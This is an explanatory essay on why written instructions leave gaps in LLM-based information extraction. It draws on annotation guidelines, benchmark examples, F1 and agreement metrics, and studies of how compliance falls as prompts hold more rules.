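# Gaps between task instructions and model interpretation in information extraction

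## What does it mean for extraction instructions to be incomplete?

Information extraction turns free text into structured records, such as a list of the diseases in a medical abstract or a table with one row per share sale. For a long time, the standard method was to have people label a large body of text for each new task and then train a model on it. A large language model can attempt the same task from written instructions alone. Those instructions rarely settle every case, and where they don't, the model still returns an answer, which may differ from what the person who wrote them intended. A specification gap is this kind of difference between the task someone means and the task a model carries out.

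### One notice, one record

In *Guideline Learning for In-Context Information Extraction*, Pang, Cao and colleagues (2023) worked with disclosures by Chinese listed companies. In one, shortened here, Peng Xunde holds 100 shares after a recent reduction. Earlier, on November 1, 2018, Huang Shengqiu, an actual controller of the company, reduced his holding by 168,700 shares.

The two people and the company are entities. Huang's control of the company is a relation, a labelled link between two entities. His share reduction is an event, which a system records by filling in a set of roles. Pang and colleagues ask for a table with columns for the shareholder, the number of shares traded, the start date, the end date, the number of shares held afterwards and the average price. Huang's name goes in the first column and 168,700 in the second. The text gives no price, so that column gets "none". The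 system also has to leave out the 100 shares, because Peng only holds them.

The date is harder to fill in because the table has columns for a start date and an end date, but the notice gives only one day. November 1 could go in both columns, or in the first with "none" in the second. Rereading the notice doesn't help, because the answer depends on what the table's author wants.

All of this has to reach the model through the prompt, the text it receives. At a minimum, an extraction prompt names the labels and the output format. It may also define the labels and include demonstrations, which are worked examples that pair an input with its output. Researchers call prompting without demonstrations zero-shot and prompting with a handful few-shot. For relations, Pang and colleagues gave the model a one-line definition of each label and ten demonstrations. A demonstration can convey a convention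 that the definitions omit, but the model has to infer which feature of the example mattered, and the demonstration may itself contain an error. In one of their ten demonstrations, the reasoning is that apple blossom is a component of the tree, but the answer given is Product-Producer.

Human annotators work from longer instructions called guidelines, which say what to extract and how to label it. Social scientists call them a codebook. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Relations* (2008) run to more than 30 pages and begin with a section on what can be tagged, which includes a "Reasonable Reader Rule". Experts need guidelines too, because, as Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) point out in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, even they disagree about which entities are in scope, how to treat grey-zone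 cases, and where a span (the exact stretch of text to mark) begins and ends.

The answers that annotators give become the reference labels, and a model's score is its agreement with them. Suppose annotators marked five disease mentions in an abstract and a model returns four. Three match exactly. The fourth is "cancer" where the annotators marked "breast cancer". Strict matching requires the same span and the same type, so three of the model's four outputs are right (precision 0.75) and it has found three of the five reference mentions (recall 0.60). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

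F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

Under soft matching, one character of overlap is enough for an answer to count, so the fourth answer is now correct. With the same model output, precision rises to 1.00, recall to 0.80, and F1 to 0.89.

Kim and colleagues score strictly and use soft matching only to sort the errors into four kinds: the wrong type on an overlapping span, the right type with the wrong boundaries, a reference mention missed entirely, and an output that overlaps no reference mention. *ConstructCIE* (2026), a dataset of construction accident reports, calls the "cancer" mistake under-extraction, meaning that the output covers only part of the reference span. Sometimes the problem is in the reference annotations. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023), in *GoLLIE*, found the event spans in a cybersecurity dataset so inconsistent that they ignored the spans and scored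 only the event types.

Whether "breast" belongs in the span is a convention that medical knowledge can't reveal. Kim and colleagues argue that models typically fall short on such benchmarks because they lack conventions like this one. On NCBI Disease, a corpus of medical abstracts, GPT-5's F1 score rose from 0.46 with a bare prompt to 0.73 when the prompt included the human annotation guidelines.

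### The shipments in the stock

The best-known small example comes from SemEval-2010 Task 8, a public competition in which systems received a sentence with two marked nouns and had to label the relation between them as one of nine named relations or as Other. Because the competition supplied the nouns, this is relation classification. A full extraction system would also have to find the nouns.

Pang and colleagues discuss the sentence "The shipments have arrived into the stock". Two of the nine relations could describe "shipments" and "stock". Content-Container applies when an object is physically stored in a delineated area of space, and Entity-Destination applies when an entity is moving towards a destination. Both are plausible because the shipments came to the stock and are now in it.

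The definitions include no rule for choosing between the relations. A careful reader could argue from the wording that shipments which have arrived are no longer moving towards anything, and choose Content-Container. The competition's guidelines, quoted by Pang and colleagues, resolve this with "motion verbs prevailing over stative relations". "Arrive" is a motion verb, so the answer is Entity-Destination. The rule is a tie-break that the organisers chose for their own purposes, so a model that has never encountered it can correctly interpret where the shipments were going and where they ended up, and still answer Content-Container.

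*SemEval-2010 Task 8*, the 2009 paper by Hendrickx, Kim and colleagues that announced the competition, describes its definitions of the relations as "indicative rather than complete". The organisers wanted relations that covered every pair of nouns and never overlapped, but they concluded from earlier work that no inventory does both, so they compromised. They also deliberately kept two groups of similar relations to test fine distinctions. Content-Container and Entity-Destination overlapped even though they are in different groups.

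In their later paper on the finished dataset, Hendrickx and colleagues explain the overlap by whether the situation is static or dynamic. "When I came, the apples were already put in the basket" is Content-Container, while "Then, the apples were quickly put in the basket" is Entity-Destination. Both sentences use the same motion verb, so the rule about motion verbs, in the short form that Pang and colleagues quote, gives the wrong answer for the first unless it is read together with the static–dynamic test. That test also makes the shipments example less clear than it seemed, because "have arrived" reports both a movement and its result. The competition's poster helps somewhat, because it gives "The car arrived at the station" as an example of Entity-Destination, but a model would need to see the poster too.

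The finished data contains even closer pairs. In a copy of the labelled sentences on Hugging Face, a sentence about a vessel that "was filled with nitrogen" is labelled Entity-Destination, while one about a tank that "was full of molasses" is labelled Content-Container.

People who had the guidelines handled all this well. Two annotators gave identical labels to 95.8% of the candidate sentences for Content-Container, the highest of the nine relations, and to 75.2% of those for Entity-Destination. Hendrickx and colleagues credit "relatively clear criteria" for the high agreement on Content-Container, but concede that their search patterns for it relied on obvious containers such as boxes and suitcases, which must have made the work easier. The percentages are also not corrected for chance. The organisers removed sentences on which the annotators could not reach a consensus, so some of the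 most doubtful cases never became test items, and benchmark scores don't measure how a model would handle them.

### What the author means, what the words allow, what the model does

Pang and colleagues use the term target concept for the labelling that a task's author intends for every possible input, including inputs the guidelines never mention. This is an idealisation, since few authors decide how to label every sentence in advance, but it gives the other terms something to refer to.

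For an input x, let c(x) be the label under the target concept, A(x) the set of labels the instructions allow, and m(x) the label the model gives. With only the one-line definitions, A(x) for the shipments sentence contains both Content-Container and Entity-Destination. The correct label c(x) is Entity-Destination, but m(x) may be either. The instructions are incomplete at x because they allow more than one label. Adding the motion-verb rule is meant to leave only c(x) in A(x).

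If the instructions permit two labels for each of 20 sentences in a dataset, they allow 2^20 (over a million) ways to label the dataset, and the author intends only one of them. But if the 20 sentences are all of the same kind, one good rule can settle them all.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) similarly define underspecification in prompts generally as the omission of essential requirements "such that multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". Their experiments also show that an omission need not cause an error. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and o3-mini on explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions, and in 41.1% of cases the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only under some condition, the share fell to 22.9%. None of these tasks is extraction, but a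 rule like the one about motion verbs is conditional, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often a model will guess such a rule unaided.

When a model's label differs from the intended one, the cause may be the instructions, a consistent tendency of the model, or an isolated error on one input.

Instructions are incomplete when they allow more than one labelling of a case that occurs in the data. Take the prompt "List all the persons" and the sentence "She hired Maria". In ACE05, "She" is a person mention because the annotators marked pronouns as persons, but in CoNLL03 it is not. Both are standard news datasets. Sainz and colleagues use this contrast to argue that label names don't give enough information for extraction. A model that returns only "Maria" is right on CoNLL03 and wrong on ACE05, and the prompt doesn't specify which dataset's rules apply.

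A divergent reading occurs when a model consistently handles a kind of case in a way the author of the instructions did not intend. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5 on ten NCBI Disease abstracts with the full human guidelines in the prompt. Its most frequent error, made seven times, was missing mentions of general disease classes. The model recognised a condition in a sentence of the form "X is an autosomal recessive disorder" but tended to miss conditions that appeared as a list of features. For instance, in a phrase about a family with "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature", it left all three unmarked. It seems to have taken them for symptoms, which is medically defensible but differs from the annotators' view. This explanation is a hypothesis, since it rests on only seven errors in ten abstracts and a language model wrote it. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM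 Annotators* (2025), an earlier case study from the same group, gives a simpler example in which the model expected "MD" as the abbreviation of myotonic dystrophy, but the texts used "DM".

A rule-following failure is an error that a model makes on a case its instructions settle, even though it applies the same rule correctly elsewhere. For example, Pang and colleagues' prompts include the rule that the number of shares held after a reduction is not itself a reduction. If a model applies this rule correctly in 49 notices but reports Peng's 100 remaining shares as a sale in the fiftieth, it has failed to follow the rule.

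Pang and colleagues checked by hand how often models' answers agreed with the rules the models had cited. Out of 50 responses, 88% agreed for gpt-3.5-turbo and 98% for GPT-4, using 2023 versions. The remaining 12% and 2% may be failures to follow a rule, but the check did not establish whether the model applied the same rule correctly to other inputs. If it never did, the model had interpreted the rule differently than intended.

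Incomplete instructions and divergent readings often occur together, because a model may develop a consistent way of handling cases the guidelines don't cover. But instructions can be incomplete without the model having a consistent reading, as when it labels "She" a person one day and not the next. A divergent reading can also arise where the author of the instructions thought the wording was plain, and the author will then be inclined to call it a mistake. One wrong label doesn't show whether the author is right. People can debate whether the instructions allow one answer or two for a given input by examining the instructions and the data, without running a model. Seeing whether a model is consistent requires many inputs of the same kind.

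### Underspecification as an explanation for weak scores

By 2023 several evaluations had found that prompted language models did much worse at extraction than models trained for the purpose. Pang and colleagues named "underspecified task description" as a primary reason. The target concept of an extraction task is intricate and a prompt has limited room, so the model's interpretation of the concept may differ from what the prompt writer intended. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), in its review of earlier work, also links incomplete task descriptions to "specification-heavy tasks", and extraction fits that description well.

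The study tried to explain a large shortfall. With the one-line definitions and ten demonstrations in its prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo scored an F1 of 62.7 out of 100 on 1,000 of the SemEval sentences. The best trained model scored 91.3.

Underspecification surely accounts for some of the 29-point gap, as the shipments sentence shows, but probably not all of it. As Pang and colleagues argue, a model trained on the competition's 8,000 training sentences learns conventions that no prompt spelled out. But it also learns accidental patterns in the collection, such as the many boxes and suitcases, that aren't part of anyone's target concept. The prompted model was also weak by present standards. Pang and colleagues' proposed remedy, in which a model writes new rules from its own errors, closed only a small part of the gap.

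In Pang and colleagues' tests on company notices about share reductions, the prompted model scored 60.9 and a trained model scored 68.6. They considered the automatically generated reference labels noisy, so they relabelled the test documents by hand. Against the new labels, the prompted model scored 74.9 and the trained model scored 64.4. The trained model had presumably learned the quirks of the automatic labels along with the task, and some of the prompted model's answers that had been marked wrong were correct.

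## Why can't the instructions state every edge case?

Annotation projects rarely begin with finished guidelines. In the usual routine, as Kim and colleagues describe it, several annotators label the same pilot documents, and the team measures how often they agree. The team then works through the disagreements, a step called moderation, and rewrites the guidelines before the next round. Annotators who join later train on a small set of documents with reference labels. If their answers differ too much from those labels, the team retrains them or, preferably, clarifies the guidelines.

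Much of a mature guideline document is therefore a record of past disagreements. Version 6.2 of the ACE relation guidelines, from April 2008, takes 33 pages to cover six relation types and their 17 subtypes. The Linguistic Data Consortium had already reached version 5.8.3 in July 2005.

The entry for Employment shows how the guidelines grow long. The relation holds only where a reader can reasonably assume that the organisation pays the person. Judging this for sports teams often takes specialist knowledge, so the Linguistic Data Consortium gave sports its own subtype. Members of a parliament or a supreme court go under Membership, but an elected representative's link to the place he or she represents goes under Employment. "Senate Majority Leader Trent Lott (R-Miss.)" therefore yields one Membership relation, with the Republican party, and one Employment relation, with Mississippi. When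 the choice between the two is still unclear, the instruction is to "choose Membership and move on".

Even after years of revision, the instructions contain slips. The phrase "he and a hunting partner" appears twice as a worked example, with its tense marked as present in one place and unspecified in the other.

### What stays with the original team

Rounds of discussion change the annotators as well as the written instructions, but a project can publish only the instructions. A codebook by the political scientist Tom Hunter suggests how much this can matter, although it is for classification rather than extraction. Coders use it to label statements about European Council summits as credit-claiming, credit-sharing, blame-shifting or descriptive. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) compares two measurements of agreement between coders using it. Hunter reported a Krippendorff's alpha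 of 0.78 after several rounds of coder training and codebook refinement. In a 2026 study by Eddie Yang and colleagues, independent coders who worked from the released codebook reached about 0.43.

Alpha compares the disagreement among coders with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If random labelling would make two coders disagree on half the statements, an alpha of 0.78 means they actually disagree on 11%, and an alpha of 0.43 means they disagree on 28.5%.

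The comparison isn't an experiment, since different people did the coding, perhaps with different care. Tai and Li conclude only that some boundaries may depend on conventions the released text doesn't record. Part of the drop may also come from errors in the text rather than omissions, since the codebook gave conflicting guidance on statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do, a conflict Tai and Li later fixed. Still, a drop that large is hard to explain by carelessness alone.

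Some conventions stay unwritten because they seem too obvious to mention. Srivastava, Pati and Yao (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning LLMs for Event Extraction with Annotation Guidelines*, point out that Transport and Extradite in the ACE event guidelines both involve moving someone, and that the guidelines never state that only extradition is legally enforced. Any annotator knows this, and a model very likely does too, so this omission may do little harm. But an author who omits what seems obvious will sometimes omit things that are obvious only to the team.

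Sometimes even the written instructions are missing. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, examined ERASER, a benchmark in which people marked the passages that support an answer. They found information about the annotators for only three of its seven datasets, and no description of the instructions even for those three.

### A friend he has never met

Recording every convention would still leave cases that the team never discussed. The ACE subtype Lasting-Personal, for example, covers friendships, affairs and similar ties between people. The Linguistic Data Consortium requires that the relationship involve personal contact, or a reasonable assumption of it, and that it exist outside the interaction mentioned in the text. The first requirement rules out "Gore's supporters", and the second rules out "his visitors".

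Neighbors don't always have personal contact, but annotators may tag words like "neighbor" and "classmate" in general, as long as the ordinary use of the word tends to imply such contact.

In the invented sentence "He messages a friend in Ohio every night, though they have never met," the relationship plainly outlasts any one exchange, so it meets the second condition. The first condition is harder to judge. "Friend" normally implies personal contact, as "neighbor" does, which is a reason to tag the relationship. But the rest of the sentence cancels that implication. Nightly messages may themselves count as personal contact, though. The Consortium explains the phrase as having "spent time with the other party", which fits either view.

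The Reasonable Reader Rule doesn't help. It tells annotators to tag a relation only if every reasonable interpretation of the sentence includes it, but this sentence isn't ambiguous. Everyone can agree on what the two friends do and still disagree about whether to call it personal contact. In the notation of the previous section, A(x) contains both Lasting-Personal and "no relation".

Adding a line to the instructions, such as "online contact counts", would settle the Ohio case. Someone would then have to decide whether that line covers two people who play the same online game every evening but have never exchanged a word.

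Kim and colleagues found a similar problem in the NCBI Disease guidelines, which exclude general terms such as "disease" and "syndrome", with an exception for "cancer" and "tumor". The guidelines had no explicit rule for conditions that appear as a list of features, like the "short stature" that GPT-5 left unmarked, so Kim and colleagues had the model write one. With the new rule in its prompt, GPT-5 marked all three conditions in that sentence. It also began to mark "copper accumulation" in the description of another disorder, where the human annotators had marked nothing. The new rule excluded biological processes, but copper building up in the liver could be read as either a process or a condition. A human expert might have drafted a better rule, but any rule about conditions would still have borderline cases.

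### Rare cases and leftover classes

The number of edge cases depends on how much text the project has to process. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that the range of possible wordings grows with a corpus, so borderline and outlying cases keep appearing.

A pilot can't catch every edge case. Suppose, for illustration, that one kind of edge case occurs in one document per thousand. A pilot of 100 documents has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of containing none, but a corpus of 100,000 documents will contain around 100. If there are 200 such kinds, all equally rare and independent, the pilot will reveal about 19 of them on average. Although each kind would be rare enough to ignore on its own, about 18% of all documents will contain at least one.

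Real pilots can be smaller than that. Kim and colleagues used ten abstracts to imitate the early stage of an annotation project, and they warn that a sample this small may miss substantial patterns of error in the wider dataset.

Authors often handle cases they haven't foreseen by adding a class called Other. BFRS, a dataset of news reports on political violence in Pakistan, has twelve event types, and Tai and Li found that its entry for Other consists mainly of exclusions. It covers incidents that are "not easily categorized", and coders are to use it when an event fits none of the remaining categories. Any vagueness in the definitions of the other eleven types therefore makes Other vague too. For example, the definition of Assassination requires deliberate targeting, but a clarification extends the label to bodies found with bullet wounds. A report of an unexplained body could therefore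 go under Assassination or Other.

The leftover class, "Other", makes up only 6.5% of the BFRS corpus. In the credit-claiming data, the leftover class is "descriptive", which covers statements that assign neither credit nor blame, and it makes up 60.5%.

Both of those are classification tasks, but extraction also has a leftover class, usually a much bigger one, made up of all the text that annotators leave unmarked. The NCBI Disease guidelines partly define this class by listing things not to annotate. ACE has an explicit Other among its eight syntactic classes, for relations whose grammar fits none of the seven defined constructions. Relations in Other must still satisfy the same strict standard of reading, and the Consortium advises annotators to consider them more carefully than the rest.

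### Criteria that arrive with the outputs

Instructions often omit an edge case because their writer hasn't decided how to handle it, not only because the writer failed to write the decision down or hadn't yet met the case. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed this in an extraction task. They gave nine practitioners experienced in building language-model systems a prompt that had GPT-3.5-Turbo extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, though one participant switched to a different task. The participants graded outputs as good or bad and used a tool called EvalGen to turn their criteria into automatic checks.

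Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They describe a catch-22 behind it, in which people needed criteria to grade outputs but could only work out their criteria by grading.

The prompt included the instruction "Do not extract hashtags as entities", which participants read in two ways. Given a tweet containing #Nike, one participant wanted Nike left out of the output, while another wanted it extracted without the hash sign. A third noticed that the model handled hashtags inconsistently and began to reconsider what the rule should be, saying "it's hard to know until you see it".

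Some of this drift seems to come from people settling for what the model can do, rather than discovering what they meant. Two participants started by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often that happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. The participants also hadn't written the original prompt and had at most 40 minutes, so someone with a long-standing research question might drift less.

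Later work supports the basic observation, though in a task other than extraction. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers) and ten lay users to write criteria for judging a model's advice, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three model answers. The criteria changed between the two stages, and in the second they converged on features present in the answers. Szymanski and colleagues see a risk that people will fit their criteria to flawed outputs. Because everyone saw outputs in the second stage, the design can't separate the effect of reading them from the effect of thinking again. The experts wrote many of their criteria from the prompt alone, which suggests that experience can help people identify some criteria they would otherwise find only by reading outputs.

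People are also inconsistent. In another study outside extraction, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them it would come up again. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect consistency). But the average rating rose by only 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant, and the weight the researchers gave to criteria such as originality and feasibility stayed stable. Some apparent changes in criteria may therefore be noise in how people apply the same criteria. A guideline should be updated when its author's criteria change, but not to capture a passing mood.

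If the author has not yet decided how to treat hashtags, the target concept c(x) has no value for tweets that contain them, so the author can't state one in the instructions.

### Could a more careful author finish the job?

Much of this is ordinary carelessness, which a more careful author could reduce by writing down the team's conventions, stating some conditions for what belongs in Other, and reading many outputs before finalising the instructions. Nakamura and colleagues found, again in classification, that clarifying an underspecified codebook raised agreement among human coders and also between humans and models. A rule can cover any number of sentences its author never saw, so the endless supply of new sentences doesn't by itself make complete instructions impossible.

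Careful instructions seem to work better for some concepts than for others. In BC5CDR, a corpus of medical abstracts, Kim and colleagues cite agreement among annotators of 96.05% for chemicals and 87.49% for diseases. Agreement is probably lower for diseases because they shade into symptoms and processes in a way that chemicals don't, rather than because the team took less care over them.

An author can remove the remaining doubt only by replacing words that need judgement, like "personal contact", with tests that don't. At the extreme, the rules become purely mechanical, like one that Pang and colleagues used in their work on company notices. Their program marked every string of the form "{number} shares" as a possible sign of an event. This rule gives everyone who runs it identical results, but it marks the 100 shares that Peng Xunde still holds as well as the 168,700 that Huang Shengqiu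 sold, and it would miss a sale reported as "his entire stake". Pang and colleagues sensibly used it only to collect candidates, then used a language model to identify which were events.

Nakamura and colleagues describe a tension between reliability, which means getting the same answer from every coder, and validity, which means measuring the concept the researcher has in mind. Counting a keyword is trivially replicable but usually misses the concept. Holistic judgement gets closer to the concept but leaves more to the individual reader. They conclude that any codebook that is both usable and valid will keep some ambiguity, however carefully it is drafted. They argue for this conclusion but do not measure it, and it applies most strongly to good codebooks. In a bad codebook, a single clarification can improve both reliability and validity.

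Chiang and Lee tested how instructions affect annotation by paying crowd workers to mark the important words in film reviews and commonsense questions, a task fairly close to marking spans. Some workers got vague instructions, some got vague instructions with example annotations, and some got a precise test that counted a word as important if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer. Adding examples did not raise agreement, but the precise test did on some of the data. The precise test also produced the shortest annotations on both datasets. If a review calls a film "brilliant" and "masterful", removing either word alone might not lower a reader's confidence, so a worker who follows the test could mark neither. The purpose of the annotations determines whether this is a better definition of importance or a different concept.

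The instruction to choose Membership and move on involves the same trade-off on a small scale. In principle, it settles every case between Employment and Membership. But some of the people labelled as members are really employees, and anyone who later counts members from the data will count them too. Two annotators can also still disagree about whether a case is unclear.

A careful author could in principle cover every edge case in one fixed corpus, without resorting to mechanical rules, by reading every document and ruling on each doubtful case. But the resulting instructions might not fit into a prompt, and the author would have labelled the corpus by hand in the process of writing them.

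## Would a longer prompt close the gap?

In 2023, a full set of guidelines often didn't fit into a prompt. A model's context window is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle at once. The version of gpt-3.5-turbo that Pang and colleagues used had a window of 4,096 tokens, which had to hold the instructions, the demonstrations, the document and the answer. They therefore kept only company notices shorter than 1,000 Chinese characters, which left 165 of the 1,138 test documents about shareholders increasing their stakes.

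Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) also ran into the input limit in *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Augmented Instructions for Fine-grained Information Extraction*. They wanted to give the model extraction rules, an output format and examples for every type of information. Putting all of that into one prompt would have far exceeded the limit, so they made each type a separate task with its own prompt.

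### Does the text fit now?

The ACE relation guidelines are 33 pages long. A page with examples and tables has perhaps 300 to 500 words, and English text averages about four tokens for every three words, so the document is probably between 13,000 and 22,000 tokens. That is three to five times the 2023 limit, not counting the text to extract from.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) used context windows of 200,000 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1,000,000 for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The ACE guidelines would fill at most 11% of the smaller window and about 2% of the larger. The two open-weight Qwen models that Eliav hosted locally also had room for roughly 200,000 tokens. Many codebooks are much shorter than the ACE guidelines. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026), a prompt for classifying tweets on 25 variables, with 28 worked examples, takes about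 5,700 tokens, which would have overflowed the context window in 2023 but fits easily now.

Cost can still matter. Sending 20,000 tokens of guidelines with each of 100,000 documents requires processing two billion tokens, although providers usually charge less for text that repeats at the start of every prompt. But for most projects, fitting the guidelines into the prompt is no longer the obstacle.

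Models can also find facts in a text of that length. Eliav generated an encyclopedia of 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, put parts of it into the prompt, and asked for single facts, such as the name of a star. All five models answered at least 98% of these questions correctly with up to 64,000 tokens of text. But at 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 found only 38% of the facts when the encyclopedia was in plain text, compared with 82% to 87% in three other formats.

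Those questions name the thing to look up, though, whereas an annotator has to notice without being asked that, for example, the rule about neighbors applies to a sentence. Some of Eliav's other questions stated a false value and asked whether it was right, and the results suggest that this difference matters. With 64,000 tokens of text, Claude Haiku 4.5 was still near perfect on the direct questions, but it declined to answer 70% of the questions with a false premise. It often failed to use the same kind of fact that it could retrieve when asked directly.

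### Nineteen requirements at once

Yang and colleagues also measured the effect of adding more instructions to a prompt. They assembled 60 requirements, 20 for each of their three tasks, which cover code, travel and products. None of these tasks is extraction. Some requirements came from prompts that developers had published, and GPT-4o proposed others by brainstorming or by criticising sample outputs. The researchers kept those that at least one of three human annotators considered important. A script or a language model checked every output against every requirement, and a human reviewer agreed with 95.6% of the language model's verdicts in a sample.

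Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but when the prompt stated 19 together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Yang and colleagues later added two tasks, health advice and lesson planning, where the average fell from 95.0% to 78.5%. They report that the results also hold for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer reasoning model.

Compliance fell by more than 5% on average for only 37.5% of the requirements, but for a few it fell much further. It fell by 81.3% for GPT-4o on "use analogies and examples" and by 63.9% for Llama on a requirement to mention whether transport would be available.

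In 11.4% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered compliance with the other by more than 5%. For instance, asking for an explanation that a beginner could follow conflicted with asking for a description of the error handling. Yang and colleagues see no obvious conflict behind the lost analogies, and attribute such cases to the models' limited ability to follow instructions. But their list for explaining code also limits the answer to 500 words, and an explanation that has to cover the dependencies, side effects, edge cases and order of execution may have no room left for an analogy.

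Extraction has less of this problem, because a rule about pronouns doesn't compete for space with a rule about dates. But extraction rules can still conflict. For example, the rule that made GPT-5 mark "short stature" also made it mark "copper accumulation".

### From one rule to all of them

An average of 85% can sound respectable, but someone who needs every rule to hold in the same output should look at a different number. If 19 rules each hold in 85% of outputs and the failures are independent, the share of outputs in which all 19 hold is

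0.85^19 ≈ 0.046

or about 5%. Independence is only one possibility. If the same 15% of outputs broke every rule, the other 85% would be perfect. It is also possible that no output is perfect, since 19 rules at 85% means almost three broken rules per output on average. The average alone can't distinguish these cases.

Real failures aren't independent. Two rules may depend on the same feature of the output, and a difficult input can cause several errors at once. Where two rules conflict, obeying one makes the model more likely to break the other, which lowers the share of perfect outputs instead of raising it.

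*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured how often failures on different rules coincide. The study gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, short writing tasks with 1 to 12 rules, drawn from a pool of 36 that a program could check. Failures were most strongly correlated for rules that share a feature. For example, the correlation was 0.50 between a rule that fixed the number of sentences and one that required the sentences' first letters to spell a word. An answer with the wrong number of sentences usually breaks both. Across all pairs, the average correlation was only 0.067, and Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent.

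That conclusion needs care when the figures pool different models or documents. With eight rules, the models met each rule 40.7% of the time on average and met all eight 5.7% of the time. Raising that average to the eighth power gives 0.08%, about a seventieth of the real figure. Most of the difference probably comes from pooling strong models with weak ones, since a few strong models can produce most of the perfect outputs. A corpus that mixes easy and hard documents should have the same effect, so multiplying corpus-wide averages will tend to underestimate the number of perfect records.

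The models also differed in how they failed. Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of individual rules but produced a perfect response only 12.4% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1% of rules and produced a perfect response 39.4% of the time. Vasileva attributes this difference to how strongly each model's failures are correlated. Gemini often omitted the tags meant to enclose its answer, so the checker also scored its reasoning, and such a response can break many rules at once. Similarly, a broken output file in an extraction task loses every field it contains.

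### Newer models and longer lists

By Vasileva's measure, even GPT-5.5 produced a perfect response less than half the time once there were seven rules, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer. These thresholds probably understate how many rules models can follow in extraction, because many of the tested rules were puzzles, such as avoiding a common letter or making each sentence longer than the last. As the list grew, compliance fell most for rules that needed continuous counting and barely fell for a rule that banned one word. The extraction rule "Don't mark general terms such as disease" seems closer to the word ban.

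In an older paper, *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 kept to a set number of characters per line 99% and 97% of the time when that was the only instruction. With five other instructions present, they did so 20% and 2% of the time.

Eliav used simpler rules and longer lists. Five of the rules were fixed, including a word count and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required the model to include or avoid particular words. The table gives the share of essays that met every rule.

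| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% |

This is a strict score. If failures were independent, Sonnet's 23.8% at 40 rules would mean it met each rule about 96% of the time, which many annotation projects would accept. Eliav also found that the layout of the rules (markdown, plain text, prose or a table) made little consistent difference, although Gemini did much worse with prose and tables at 40 rules or more. Moving the rules from the system prompt, a standing block of instructions, into the user's message helped some models and hurt others.

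In all of these tests, most or all of the rules apply to every response, but most of a long guideline is irrelevant to any given sentence. For example, only a few lines in the 30-odd pages of the ACE guidelines apply to "Senate Majority Leader Trent Lott (R-Miss.)", and the model has to find them and ignore the rest.

Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026) come closer to that situation in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*. They took 3,200 instructions from the files that coding assistants load at the start of every session, and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 rewrite most of them as checkable rules about the words in a response. Most of the rewritten rules applied to only one format, such as an email. They then set 60 writing tasks in six formats and varied how many instructions the model received.

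With 40 instructions loaded, Sonnet 5.5 followed 91% of the instructions that applied to the task, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 27%. With all 3,200 loaded, each model followed only 5% of those same instructions. The full set fitted easily in the context window, since it is about 125,000 tokens at a typical 39 tokens per instruction.

As more instructions were loaded, Sonnet followed more of them at first and then fewer. After a correction for chance matches, it followed about 24 relevant instructions with 200 loaded, and only 4 with all 3,200. The ACE guidelines are about as long as 340 to 560 of these instructions, which is past the size at which both models did best in the largest test.

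I would be wrong to read that as a limit for extraction, however tempting the comparison is.

The larger files contained more instructions that applied, as well as more that didn't, so the model had to follow more instructions in a single response. By contrast, an extraction rule usually governs one decision at a time. Liu and colleagues also cite two studies of real configuration files for coding assistants, which found no drop in compliance as the files grew, though the studies covered only a small range of sizes.

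The most direct evidence from extraction is more encouraging. GPT-5's score on NCBI Disease rose when Kim and colleagues added the full human guidelines to the prompt, so the benefit of the added content outweighed any harm from the extra length.

### Too many fields

Extraction has its own length problem, in the output. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 35 PDF documents, each paired with a schema (a formal list of the fields to fill in and their types).

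The longest documents were credit agreements, which averaged 137 pages but had a schema of only 13 fields. The four GPT and Gemini models got between 81% and 87% of those fields right. The two Claude models scored zero because their interface rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages. Company financial reports were less than half as long, but their schema had 369 fields, and none of the six models produced a valid output for any of the seven reports.

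The number of fields only partly explains the failures. The schema for research papers had just 16 fields, but one of them was the list of references, so a complete answer ran to about 25,000 tokens. Only 39% of the attempts on those papers were valid. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that output length predicts failure better than document length does.

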